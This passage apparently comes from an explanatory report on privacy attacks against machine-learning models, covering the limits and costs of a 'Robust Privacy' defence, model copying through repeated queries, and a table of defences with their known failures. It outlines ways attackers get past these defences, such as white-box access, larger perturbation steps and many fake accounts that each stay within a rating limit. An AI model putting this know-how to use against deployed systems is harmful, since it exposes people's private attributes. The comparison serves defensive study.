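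The attacker in these tests sees only labels, but one with white-box access could run the original model without the noisy copies. The researchers used the attack's recommended settings and didn't test an attacker who takes larger steps to get beyond the protected distance. Smith and colleagues' experiments on faces showed how much changing the settings can weaken a defence.

The defence also requires a lot of computation. Each query needed up to 100 runs of the model in the face test and 5,000 in the age test. More runs improve both accuracy and privacy, so a service that uses fewer runs to save money loses some of each.

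Robust Privacy doesn't stop an attacker from sending the model many different queries and training a copy on the answers. In the researchers' test on an image classifier, the copy got worse mainly when the protected model did. A copy can capture broad patterns, such as the link between income and marriage, without the attacker sending any query that looks like an attack on a particular person.

| Defence | Attributes covered | Attack tested | Known failure |
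|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the attribute out | The named attribute | Inferring race or sex from predictions | Proxies and known outcomes can still reveal it |
| Placement in a decision tree | The named attribute | White-box attack on the steak survey | Only one attribute can be at the top |
| Balancing groups (*Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*) | The named attribute, across named groups | Confidence-based and label-only attacks on marital status | The ordinary attack still works |
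| Rounding scores | All | Black-box face reconstruction | The label may still change |
| Hiding scores | All | Label-only attacks on marital status and age group | Label-only attacks survive |
| Monitoring queries (Ko and colleagues) | All in principle; tested only on images | Label-only face reconstruction | Attacks that need few queries, and white-box access |
| Limiting new records | All | Poisoned recommenders with a cap on ratings per user | Many fakes that each stay within the limit |
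| Differential privacy | All, for each person's own record | Attacks on genes, ethnicity, race and randomly chosen attributes | Patterns across the population |
| Robust Privacy | All inputs, but only for changes within the protected distance | Label-only attacks on age and faces | White-box access, copied models and large jumps between values |
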